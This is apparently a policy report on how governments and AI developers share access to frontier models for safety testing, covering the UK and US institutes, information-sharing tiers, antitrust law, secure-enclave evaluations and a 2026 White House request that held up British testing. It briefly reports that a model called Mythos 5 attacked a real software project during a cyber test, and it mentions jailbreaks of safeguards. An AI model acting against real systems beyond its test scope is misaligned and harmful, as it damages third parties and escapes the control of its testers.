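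The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (December 2025) is more definite. Under it, the company will give AISI "priority technical access" to its most advanced models and exchange technical information with it about new capabilities, economic effects and security risks. The memorandum runs for 36 months but is voluntary and not legally binding. It doesn't define "priority", so AISI could receive a model before other outsiders and still have too little time to test it.

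Google DeepMind had also worked with AISI without this memorandum, since November 2023. On the day the government published it, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a broader research programme for the company and AISI. The two organisations will study how to monitor a model's written reasoning, how a model that follows its instructions can still harm a user's wellbeing, and how AI could affect the economy. The company will share private models, data and ideas with AISI, and they will publish some of the findings together.

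The government also wants other things from Google DeepMind. Under the same memorandum, the company may offer engineers to help government departments and will give British scientists priority access to its research tools. This could make ministers reluctant to upset the company over a bad test result. The memorandum partly addresses this conflict of interest, since taking part must not help or harm Google DeepMind when it competes for government contracts. That protects other suppliers, but it doesn't protect AISI's testers from political pressure.

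### When developers test each other

In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal tests on models the other had released, and each published a report. They called the exercise a pilot "alignment evaluation", a test of whether models behave as their developers intend.

Developers have some advantages as testers. They know how such models work, they have their own private tests, and they have little reason to overlook a competitor's faults, though they also have a reason to exaggerate them. Neither company saw the other's unreleased models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees this lack of access as a possible weakness, because the public was already using the models by the time of the tests.

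Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that American antitrust law may discourage closer cooperation. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal whatever the reasons for them, including those between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

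Felstead thinks that testing each other's models and sharing incident reports are unlikely to cause developers serious legal trouble. If someone did sue, the developers would probably win under the rule of reason. The greater danger is that they might learn a competitor's plans, either from an unreleased model or from a conversation about when it will be ready to test. A government institute doesn't sell models, so it can receive them from several competitors with less of this risk, provided it doesn't pass on their commercial secrets.

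Agreements to act on the results are riskier. Felstead considers four ways in which developers might pause work after a model fails a safety test:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails | High, because a court could see it as an agreement to limit output |
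| Each developer signs with the same outside auditor and pauses if anyone's model fails | Still a concern, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers' case |
| The law requires them to pause | None |

Sharing testing is safer for developers than agreeing on what to do about a bad result. Judging by their published terms, the agreements that CAISI and AISI have made with developers avoid this problem because they don't require any company to stop work when a competitor's model fails.

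Legal guidance on cooperation between competitors has been less clear since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew guidelines from 2000 on how they would judge it. Felstead suggests replacing them with guidelines that protect AI safety research. But private companies and state attorneys general can also bring antitrust cases, so a promise from the two agencies wouldn't remove the risk.

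A 1993 law already makes courts apply the rule of reason to many joint research contracts, and partners who notify the government can avoid triple damages. Felstead thinks the law would cover joint work on safety tests, but probably not an agreement to pause. He proposes that Congress add a narrow exception for pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger. He also supports a separate exemption for sharing information about the risks of advanced models, similar to the one Congress created for cybersecurity threats in 2015. Until Congress acts, developers can ask the Justice Department for its view of a project before they start it.

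Antitrust law may not be the main obstacle to testing, though. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without any special exemption, after the agencies had withdrawn their guidelines. Fear of a lawsuit may have kept them from sharing unreleased models, but they would also have had ordinary business reasons to keep those from a competitor. A new exemption would reduce the legal risk but leave those business reasons in place.

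### Which promises can anyone check?

| Deal | Who gives access | Who tests | Who sees the results | What is binding | How a party can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK, 2024 | Developers, under their own agreements | Both institutes | The institutes and the developer, then the public in part | Published summary lists only intentions | No published terms |
| UK–Australia, 2026 | Nobody | No tests announced | The two governments share information | Published overview lists only aims | No published terms |
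| UK–Canada, 2026 | Nobody | Both may coordinate tests later | The two governments, partly through the Five Eyes | No binding terms announced | No published terms |
| UK–Norway, 2026 | Nobody | No tests announced | The two governments share knowledge | Nothing | Stop taking part |
| CAISI and five developers, 2024–2026 | The developer | CAISI, sometimes with other US agencies | US government experts and the developer | Access is voluntary | No published terms |
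| UK–Google DeepMind, 2025 | Google DeepMind | AISI | AISI and the company, with some joint publications | Nothing | Stop taking part, or let it lapse after 36 months |
| OpenAI–Anthropic, 2025 | Each used the other's public models | Both companies | Both companies and the public | No lasting commitment announced | The pilot has ended |

As far as the public record shows, none of these deals gives anyone a legal right to test a model. They differ more in how easily an outsider could tell whether a party has kept its word. Britain and the United States planned at least one joint test, and outsiders can confirm that they published two. Google DeepMind's promise of priority access is firmly worded but hard to check, because the memorandum sets no deadline and doesn't name any models. The American institute's 2024 agreements are also hard to check, because NIST didn't explain which new models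 count as "major". Britain and Canada have committed to regular exchanges but not to coordinated evaluations. Britain and Norway could meet their commitments by holding a few meetings, even if they then decided against further work.

A cautiously worded agreement can still produce good results. The British and American institutes' agreement said only that they "intended" to test a public model, and within nine months they had tested two unreleased ones. They had their own tests, trained staff and developers willing to cooperate. A strongly worded agreement would achieve less without them.

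The lack of binding terms matters more when one party's interests change. AISI's access came into doubt in 2026 without anyone having to cancel an agreement. A notice period would at least give an institute time to finish a test or find another source of access.

The full statement with Norway, which contains almost no commitments, is public, as is the memorandum with Google DeepMind. But NIST announced CAISI's agreements with developers without publishing their text, and the British government published only a summary of its 2024 memorandum with the United States. Without the full texts, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI may share a developer's results with AISI, or whether the developer has to agree first. Other governments therefore can't judge how much of the testing they could safely leave to either institute.

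## Which results should go to all partners, and which to one?

An institute that tests a model has the score, the test questions, the prompts that drew the best performance from the model, logs of every attempt, and perhaps some knowledge of how the developer built the model. The institute can publish the rules of the test, tell its partners the score, and show the logs to one ally or to nobody.

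*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), by Lara Thurnherr, then at King's College London, proposed a way to sort this material. Thurnherr wrote it for the British and American institutes because they dealt directly with leading developers and so knew things the Network's other members didn't.

### Two questions about each piece of information

Thurnherr starts with information that would be useful to share. It might help institutes agree about risks, which would spare developers conflicting demands and leave them fewer countries with lax rules to move to. It might make other members trust the two institutes more, or save them from repeating work. She then asks two questions:

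1. Does the information include anything sensitive or proprietary, such as a developer's trade secrets?
2. If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable AI, or harm national security?

Asking the first question protects the institute's relationship with developers, who can stop cooperating if they don't trust it. The second is harder to answer because safety research and capability research overlap. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". Testers use this instruction to find out the most a model can do, but it also makes models better at many tasks, and some developers have built it into their products.

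| Answers | What to do | Thurnherr's examples |
|---|---|---|
| No to both | Share with the whole Network | Lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Unclear to at least one, yes to neither | Decide case by case | Unfinished research, capability forecasts, detailed test methods, test results once the model is out |
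| Yes to at least one | Withhold from the Network, perhaps share with a trusted ally | Results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyberattacks on developers |

Thurnherr calls the three groups "no brainers", the "gray area" and "high trust" information. A result is "high trust" before the model's release, because competitors could learn from it what is coming. After the release it moves to the "gray area", although a detailed report might still annoy the developer.

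The Network's record fits this scheme fairly well. Its members have published standards and shared software, while Britain and the United States jointly tested unreleased models. The fit doesn't show that the scheme is right, since Thurnherr was partly describing what the institutes already did.

The scheme is easier to use than the leak calculation for clubs, because nobody has to estimate a probability. But it doesn't account for how much sharing would help. One "yes" is enough to keep information from the Network, even if the other members need it urgently.

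Thurnherr warns that the sorting will need frequent revision because the British and American institutes could lose their information advantage, and the Network could gain or lose members. If governments could force developers to hand over information, keeping developers happy would matter less. She also thinks her categories are too broad and narrower ones would produce fewer "unclear" answers.

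### One evaluation, five decisions

Suppose AISI tests whether an unreleased American model can break into a hospital's computers. AISI builds a copy of a hospital network, which contains a real flaw that the software's maker hasn't fixed.

| What AISI has | Sensitive or proprietary? | Harmful if leaked? | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test standard: how many attempts to allow, how to report uncertainty | No | No | The whole Network |
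| Detailed method: the copied network, the flaw and the best prompts | Unclear | Yes | A trusted ally at most |
| Result before release | Yes | Unclear | A trusted ally, if the developer agrees |
| Result after release | Unclear | Unclear | Decide case by case |
| Access to the model before release | Yes | Yes | A trusted ally, if the developer agrees |

Thurnherr puts detailed methods in the middle group, but this one belongs in the last group because the flaw hasn't been fixed. AISI could reconsider once hospitals have installed a repair. It could also remove the prompts and the description of the flaw, and share the rest with all ten members of the network straight away.

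The result after release needs splitting too. AISI could tell all partners that the model broke in six times out of ten, since that gives an attacker little help. It could keep the log of a successful break-in to itself, since the log might be a set of instructions.

The hardest case is an alarming result before a model's release. Hospitals across the Network may use the same flawed software, yet under the framework eight or nine of the Network's ten members wouldn't get the result. AISI could tell the software's maker about the flaw without mentioning the model, but that works only if the danger is limited to that flaw. If the model can find new flaws in almost any hospital's computer network, AISI can't give a useful warning without revealing what the model can do. Thurnherr's two questions don't help AISI weigh the hospitals' safety against the developer's trust.

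### Sorting the members

Others have proposed sorting states instead of information. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, shortly before the Network first met. They suggested three tiers:

- **Core members** have established institutes. They vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shares, so they also need strong cybersecurity.
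- **Associate members** have only begun to work on AI safety. They join working groups and see some of the shared material, but don't vote.
- **Observers** include other governments, universities and AI companies, which join particular projects.

This would give the Network a way to work with China without making it a full member. The Chinese government could be an associate, or individual Chinese research bodies could be observers.

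Even the core members wouldn't get access to unreleased models through the Network, at least for now. Adan, Guest and Araujo thought such access would let more institutes test the models and leave developers with fewer separate arrangements to manage. But they also thought developers had volunteered their models to Britain and the United States partly because those governments could put pressure on them, and the Network couldn't apply similar pressure. Developers might also hesitate to share secrets with a group that includes the EU's AI Office, which regulates them. Methods for testing national security risks might likewise stay among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence.

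CSIS wanted members that contributed more time, money and expertise to have more say, and suggested that new members might first have to show that they could contribute. It expected this to put the United States and Britain in charge. Judged only by the three joint exercises, however, Singapore would have as much say as Britain and more than the United States. CSIS also advised the Network to do a few projects well before trying to cover everything, and in 2024 thought it too early to give each member a speciality. Microsoft, which funded the report, sells AI in many countries and would benefit from the common standards that the report recommends.

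Specialisation also depends on who can design a test. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, compare four arrangements: an institute designs the test itself, works with contractors, pays others to design it independently, or leaves it to the developer. They first identify who has the necessary skills, money, security clearance and model access, then look among those candidates for the one that is quickest and sufficiently independent. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, a public body should at least be able to check its work.

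The answer can differ for two tests of the same danger. Testers may need classified information and deep access to a model to find out whether it can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, so Thurnherr and colleagues would leave the design of that test to a government institute. Another test might measure how much a model helps people use biological information that is already public. Its designers would need expert knowledge but probably no secrets, so governments could pay several outside groups to develop versions of it, and might also require developers to produce their own tests that others can check.

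Countries could use the same reasoning to divide work among themselves. Institutes in countries with leading developers could design and run the tests that require the most access, on behalf of the others. This would be efficient, but the other institutes would have to trust results they couldn't reproduce.

These proposals agree on a good deal, but they are not independent, with CSIS's the main exception. Adan, Guest and Araujo adapted their list of shareable information from a prepublication version of Thurnherr's paper, and Thurnherr, Guest and Araujo all worked on the memo about designing tests.

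### When the partner is a rival

Unlike an ally, which might leak a secret by accident, a rival might want to use it. Bucknall and his co-authors, many of them at Oxford, considered four ways joint safety work between rivals such as the United States and China could go wrong. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

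| Area of work | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
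| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are best suited to cooperation because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification is also well suited because the parties can agree in advance on what to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so that each side could confirm certain facts without seeing everything.

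These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and a single category can cover very different projects. Infrastructure, which gets some of the worst ratings, includes shared computing clusters that a rival could use to build harmful systems. Bucknall and colleagues think software such as AISI's Inspect probably exposes no secrets, so the ratings are compatible with Thurnherr's view that testing software should be shared with everyone. Evaluations vary just as much, so rivals could work together on testing whether a model invents facts and leave out tests of hacking or biological weapons.

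### The case against secrecy and tiers

Outsiders can't check a result they haven't seen. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports that people working in industry rely heavily on internal safety tests, which companies rarely share or open to outside scrutiny. Government institutes could also come to rely on tests they rarely share. Singapore's scoring error in the Network's pilot might have gone unnoticed if Singapore had tested alone and sent the score to one ally.

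A defender of secrecy could reply that one competent ally can catch many errors, and that the institute can publish more once the model is out. The institute can also describe its methods in general terms without revealing the questions, as *Between Rigor and Reality* urges companies to do. These replies are good for technical mistakes but weaker if both allies depend on the same developer's goodwill, because then neither has much reason to publish a result that would embarrass the developer.

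Tiers could also preserve the advantage of the states that already have access. A country needs experience to qualify for the top tier, but it may need access to models to gain that experience. In their study of the Network's exercises, Adan and colleagues also examined twelve evaluation projects in or about Africa. African teams that designed a test but depended on others for computing power or model access had at most partial independence. The two teams with high independence, Sunbird AI in Uganda and the South African group behind the SAfriSenti project, controlled both. This result is partly true by definition, since Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. None of the projects reported access to a model before its release, so their findings could only come after the developer had decided to release it.

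Such projects don't always need much money. Sunbird used about 20 hours on high-end chips for one of its studies, though tests of the most advanced AI agents can cost far more. Supporters of tiers also have partial answers. Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed joint funding for members with fewer resources, and CSIS expected roles to change as institutes matured. Neither guarantees a lower-tier member the chance to run a test, but the direct access that Adan and colleagues recommend would. The security argument against such access is weak for models that are already public.

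The third problem is that institutes that share too much may all use the same methods and miss the same fault. Suppose each institute's test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. Two institutes with unrelated methods would both miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), but two with identical methods would both miss it 20% of the time. Thurnherr calls this risk a research "monoculture" and adds that a strategy shared with many partners is harder to correct later. She left both concerns out of her framework.

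That omission matters because everyone receives standards and testing software under the framework, and these could make institutes think alike. A common standard can reduce the danger if it covers how to report a test but not how to design one. Institutes could then compare scores while each kept some of its own questions and prompts. For the most dangerous abilities, the Network could also require two separately designed tests, though this would give up some of the savings from specialisation.

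### Testing without seeing the secrets

Some of these disputes would be easier to settle if an institute could test a model without either side revealing its secrets. Normally, one side has to take a risk. If the institute sends its questions to the developer's computers, the developer could see them, and they might end up in a later model's training data. If the developer hands over the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the institute could leak them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that many proposals for private testing protect only the developer.

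A secure enclave can protect both. It is a computer whose chips encrypt whatever they hold in memory, so that even the company that owns the machine can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a test works:

1. One party rents the enclave and starts it. This gives that party the power to switch it off, but no other privilege.
2. The chip produces a signed digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Each party checks that the fingerprint matches the software it expects.
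3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions. Each can hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send data out.
4. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the parties have chosen.

The cloud company and the chip manufacturer would normally have to work together to break the protection, unless someone found a flaw in the hardware or software.

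AISI and Anthropic tried an early version in 2024 with OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the test took less than two hours to run after setup. But it used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions, so neither side had real secrets to protect. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (March 2025) said it was still unknown whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters.

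In the trial that Trask and colleagues published in November 2026, Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model whose weights it keeps private. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, tested it with questions that no model had processed before, on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Singapore's institute tested it with its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. A government institute could therefore test a private model from another country without revealing its questions to the developer.

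But the protection was weaker than it was designed to be. Google couldn't rewrite all of its code in a form the others could inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own services also signed and checked the proof of what the enclave was running. The evaluators, who were trying to keep their questions from Google, therefore had to trust the company more than the method is supposed to require. Half of the paper's authors are affiliated with Google, though they report these gaps openly.

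Larger models would need many enclaves working together, which Trask and colleagues have yet to try. They say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code reviews, not the extra computing. The method also suits a fixed list of questions better than a search for weaknesses, where testers adapt after every answer and talk to the developer's engineers each week.

In the imagined hospital test, a third institute could use an enclave to run AISI's method on the unreleased model without receiving a copy of either. The developer would still have to agree to the test, and the parties would have to decide beforehand whether an alarming result would go to one partner or to the whole Network.

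## What happened when the United States asked to test before Britain?

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The White House is not a party to the arrangements through which developers give AISI unreleased models. The request still put AISI's access in doubt until 12 October, when the British government announced that the institute would keep it.

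### From the June export controls to the October reversal

The United States had already cut foreign users off from Anthropic's models once that year. In June, days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both. Mythos 5 has strong hacking abilities, and Anthropic reserves it for selected organisations. One member of the House of Lords described Fable 5 as Mythos with guardrails. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. In the debate, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another peer said the company had been given less than 90 minutes.

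The government imposed the export controls after learning of a jailbreak. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* describes an open letter in which 42 security executives and researchers protested. They argued that other models, including China's Kimi 2.7, had similar abilities, so the controls mainly took good tools away from defenders. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, by Kumari, reports that the government had lifted the controls by 30 June. Anthropic could then release Fable 5 widely, but it restored Mythos 5 only for approved American organisations.

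AISI had tested both models before their release, but this did not keep them available to British companies. According to Minval Politika's Russian-language article *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, the Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a powerful hacking model, without giving it to AISI. It was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement as saying that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model. The company was working with the US government to extend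 access to more partners at home and abroad. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, another powerful hacking model, which AISI had tested in advance.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met President Trump in New York. Politico reported the White House's request on 24 September.

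The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had changed its mind, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed it in a speech the next day. He said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

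Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access came back after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1, the interruption had lasted 40 days by 11 October.

### Who confirmed what

Much of this account depends on people who would not give their names.

| Claim | Source | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its launch | AISI's letter to a parliamentary committee | Firm |
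| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release | The same letter, and AISI's published results | Firm |
| The White House asked both developers to wait | Politico's unnamed sources, and an unnamed British official who spoke to Bloomberg | Fairly firm |
| The purpose was to secure American systems first | One unnamed American official | A claim about motive that outsiders can't check |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because Washington asked it to | Suspicions among some British officials, reported by an unnamed source | Unconfirmed |
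| The White House reversed its decision | The Telegraph, then Narayan on the record | Firm on the British side |

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote the letter in September. Mint reports that he acknowledged AISI lacked Anthropic's latest model but said it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, such as Astra. The letter is good evidence of which models AISI had access to, but only weak evidence of why it lacked others.

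Whether the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 is the least certain part of the story. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states as fact that it did. Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request. The news reports don't date the request, so it could have come before or after 1 September. Anthropic could also have acted without being asked. The government had shut down Anthropic's best models in June, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public within weeks, so it had good reason to avoid another dispute.

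The British government responded to Politico's report by saying that AISI "continues to work closely" with the US government and with leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials played down the likely effect, according to Business Standard. The statement was probably true, since AISI had tested Astra only weeks before, but in it the government didn't deny the request or say whether AISI would get the next model. A Cabinet Office spokesperson had given ITPro much the same answer about Mythos 5.1 on 9 September, before the request became public.

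AISI has probably had access to at least one unreleased model since the reversal. OpenAI says the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in mid-November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The access was also deep, because AISI ran the model with its cyber safeguards off, according to the AISI cyber team's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

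The position with Anthropic is less clear. On 23 October, the company and AISI published reviews of a July incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cyber test. They were evidently still cooperating, but on an older model. When Narayan announced the reversal, he referred to "the latest generation of models" but didn't say whether this included Mythos 5.1. Outsiders may not find out, because the government gives no running commentary on which models AISI tests. Narayan told Parliament this in a written answer in January, which Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces.

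### Abandonment, entrapment and dependence

Britain's worry about losing access is familiar in the study of military alliances. Researchers use the term "alliance cohesion" for how well allies hold together when their interests diverge. "The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics" (1984), by the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, is an influential account of the problem.

Snyder thought that every ally fears abandonment and entrapment. Its partner may abandon it by leaving the alliance, changing sides, or failing to help when needed, or entrap it by dragging it into a conflict over something it cares little about.

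An ally that tries to reduce one of these fears usually increases the other. If it promises unconditional support, its partner has less reason to leave but more reason to take risks. If it keeps its promises vague, it can more easily stay out of its partner's quarrels, but the partner may start looking for a more reliable ally.

How much an ally fears abandonment depends largely on how much it needs its partner and whether it could find help elsewhere. The ally that needs the other less can set more of the terms. Suppose a testing partnership is worth 10 to Britain and 3 to the United States, and neither can replace it. If the United States insists on new terms that reduce the partnership's value to Britain by 6, Britain should accept them, since it would still gain 4. Britain can't impose terms that reduce the value to the United States by more than 3, because the Americans would do better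 to walk away.

Now suppose Britain could get testing worth 5 from other partners if this partnership ended. It would then lose only 5 by walking away, so it should refuse to make concessions worth 6, but the United States could still ask for up to 5. Britain can therefore improve its position by finding alternatives or by making itself more useful to the Americans.

The numbers are invented, but in reality too, AISI probably needs American models more than their developers or the US government need its findings.

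### How testing differs from defence

Britain's access to AI models for testing depends on both the developers and the US government, because companies control the models, whereas each government in a military alliance controls its own forces. Britain can lose access if a developer is unwilling, or if Washington objects and the developer gives way.

The United States also loses less by withholding a model than by withholding military protection. Olson and Zeckhauser pointed out that a large ally can't credibly threaten to leave a small one undefended, but early access to a model is closer to a club good, which can be denied to outsiders. American agencies can test a model themselves while AISI waits, and they lose only what AISI would have found.

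A broken promise comes to light sooner in AI testing than in a military alliance. An ally may wait decades to learn whether its partner would fight, but developers release new models every few weeks. The damage is also usually easier to repair, because AISI can test the public version of a model once it goes on sale. AISI would still lack the special access that developers give it, such as the ability to switch safeguards off. Mythos 5.1 was a harder case because Anthropic at first offered it only to American organisations.

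Entrapment is a much weaker fear here, because a test result doesn't oblige anyone to go to war. But Britain might hold back from regulating American developers for fear of losing their goodwill, even though some British politicians want stricter rules. The American government may similarly worry about being drawn into international regulation. On his trip to the United Nations in September, Burnham promoted AISI and proposed a single set of global standards, while Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". The two governments could therefore agree on AISI's results but disagree about what to use them for.

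### Three explanations for the request

The unnamed American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before American partners received the models. The White House may also have wanted to keep a national advantage or gain bargaining power over Britain. The evidence for each of these motives would look somewhat different.

| Motive | When the hold would start and end | Which models it would cover | What would bring about a reversal |
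|---|---|---|---|
| Securing US systems first | It starts before a model's release and lasts until American agencies have reviewed the model and fixed the flaws it finds | The best hacking models, whichever company makes them | The end of each review, with the United States still first in line for the next model |
| Protecting a national advantage | It lasts as long as the American lead does | The most valuable models, kept from foreign companies as well as testers | Foreign rivals catching up |
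| Gaining bargaining power | It starts shortly before or during a negotiation | Whatever Britain wants most | A British concession |

The United States may have wanted to secure its own systems first. This explanation fits the source of the request, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which deals with cyber defence. It also fits the release of Mythos 5.1, a hacking model with relaxed safeguards that Anthropic gave to American organisations first. If a new model can find flaws in almost any network, a government would understandably want to repair its own networks before sharing the model with anyone.

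GPT-6 Astra is harder to explain, because AISI could test it early despite its Critical rating for hacking. The official said that American review had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", though Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy. The official's statement could be true if American agencies had reviewed Astra before AISI did, but the reports don't say who went first.

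Kelly understood the request to cover the models launched on 22 September. If so, the hold made more sense before that date than afterward, when a foreign attacker could use the public versions. The White House might still have worried about the unrestricted versions that AISI asks for.

The American authorities could also have doubted whether AISI would contain a powerful model, since Mythos 5 had attacked a real project in July. No official quoted in the press gave this reason. American developers had similar accidents that summer, so it would be an awkward reason to single out the British.

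The reversal doesn't show whether the United States still expects to test before Britain. Seventeen days would be enough for a quick American review, but neither Narayan nor the press said that one had ended. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports only that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. If Britain no longer has to wait, the White House has abandoned its stated policy of testing first.

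American agencies may also have had too few staff to review every model quickly. Their testing centre has a small budget and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press. Other agencies could help, but even a short queue for American review could use up the time AISI has to test a model before launch.

The June controls are the best evidence that the United States was protecting a national advantage. They applied to foreign nationals in general, including employees of American AI companies, and only American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. The European Commission warned at the time that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Some British officials saw the loss of Mythos 5.1 as part of a wider protectionist trend, according to ITPro.

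But a testing institute doesn't compete with American companies, and a government worried about its lead would have more reason to stop foreign sales than foreign tests, yet OpenAI was free to sell Astra abroad. Anthropic said it wanted to bring in international partners as quickly as possible, with the US government's involvement. The reversal also came much too soon for the American lead to have disappeared. Concern about that lead may help explain why Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only at home, but it explains the request about AISI less well.

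Politico published its story two days after Burnham met Trump, in a week when the two men publicly disagreed about global rules. The Telegraph reported that the reversal followed lobbying by Narayan, but Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles that brought ministers and technology executives together.

The timing is less significant than it looks. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 three weeks before the New York meeting, and the date of the report doesn't show when the request was made. To win a concession, the United States would also have had to tell Britain what it wanted, but no American demand has become public, and the official presented the hold as routine. Britain didn't visibly give anything up either. Burnham still planned to make AI risks the main focus of Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, a plan that LBC expected to cause more friction with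 Trump.

Successful lobbying doesn't prove the hold was a bargaining move either. Narayan may have persuaded the Americans that it did more harm than good. A private concession is possible, but there is no evidence of one.

Security is the most plausible motive for the request, though protectionism may have influenced how the White House treated Anthropic's models more generally. The evidence is weakest for deliberate bargaining. But whatever its motive, the United States now has more leverage, because British ministers know it can interrupt AISI's work with a request.

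Two missing facts would help to decide between the explanations. The first is when American agencies finished reviewing Mythos 5.1, if they did. If AISI received the model just afterwards, that would support the security explanation. The second is whether the White House also asked developers to withhold models from institutes in other allied countries. If it did, the request would look more like security or protectionism, and if it singled out Britain, more like bargaining.

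### Would a coalition have kept its access?

The episode shows that a third party can interrupt access that depends on goodwill. The White House did so without breaking a contract or passing a law. It made a request, and a company with much to lose in Washington had strong reasons to comply.

The dispute doesn't show that bilateral deals generally fail. OpenAI gave AISI an unreleased model before it and another later in the year. A fair comparison with coalitions would also need one that faced the same pressure, and there isn't one, because the Network has no record of testing unreleased models. If OpenAI and Anthropic had been supplying models to all ten members, the White House could have made the same request of them, and nine institutes might have lost access instead of one.

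A coalition's protest could have had more influence. The United States lifted the June controls within weeks of the European Commission's objection, but American security experts had also objected, and there is no sign that the Commission's complaint was decisive.

Working alone may even have helped Britain in October. The White House could make an exception for a close ally with a well-known institute more easily than for a group of ten. NDTV Profit describes the outcome as preferential access for AISI. Other countries gain only if AISI shares what it learns, and AISI may now be more careful about sharing anything that would annoy Washington.

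The location of the developers therefore probably mattered more than the number of partners. Any institute that wants to test American models depends on American companies, and through them on the American government, whether it works with one partner or many.

### How Britain could become less dependent

A British law could require developers to let AISI test a model before they sell it in Britain. During the Lords debate in June, one peer proposed also giving AISI the power to delay or prevent a launch. The peer said AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Mythos and Fable before their release, and Anthropic had released the models anyway.

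Such a law would have been more useful in September than in June. A developer can answer a White House request by citing a legal duty in Britain, but it can't answer American export controls that way, because obeying either country's law would break the other's. It might then stop selling the model in Britain, leaving British users without it and AISI still unable to test it.

The government has put more emphasis on technology. The minister in the Lords described £1.6 billion of investment: £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for a plan to develop AI hardware. She wanted Britain to supply technologies "that no one else can do without". In Snyder's terms, this would make dependence more equal, because the United States would be more reluctant to cut off a country whose hardware it needed. But hardware takes years to develop, and the Americans may find other suppliers.

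Another peer, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, wanted the government to fund a British model. He said the institute could lead a team to train one for millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars. A British model could keep some public services running if American companies withdrew theirs, but it would do little for AISI, whose job includes finding out what the most advanced foreign models can do.

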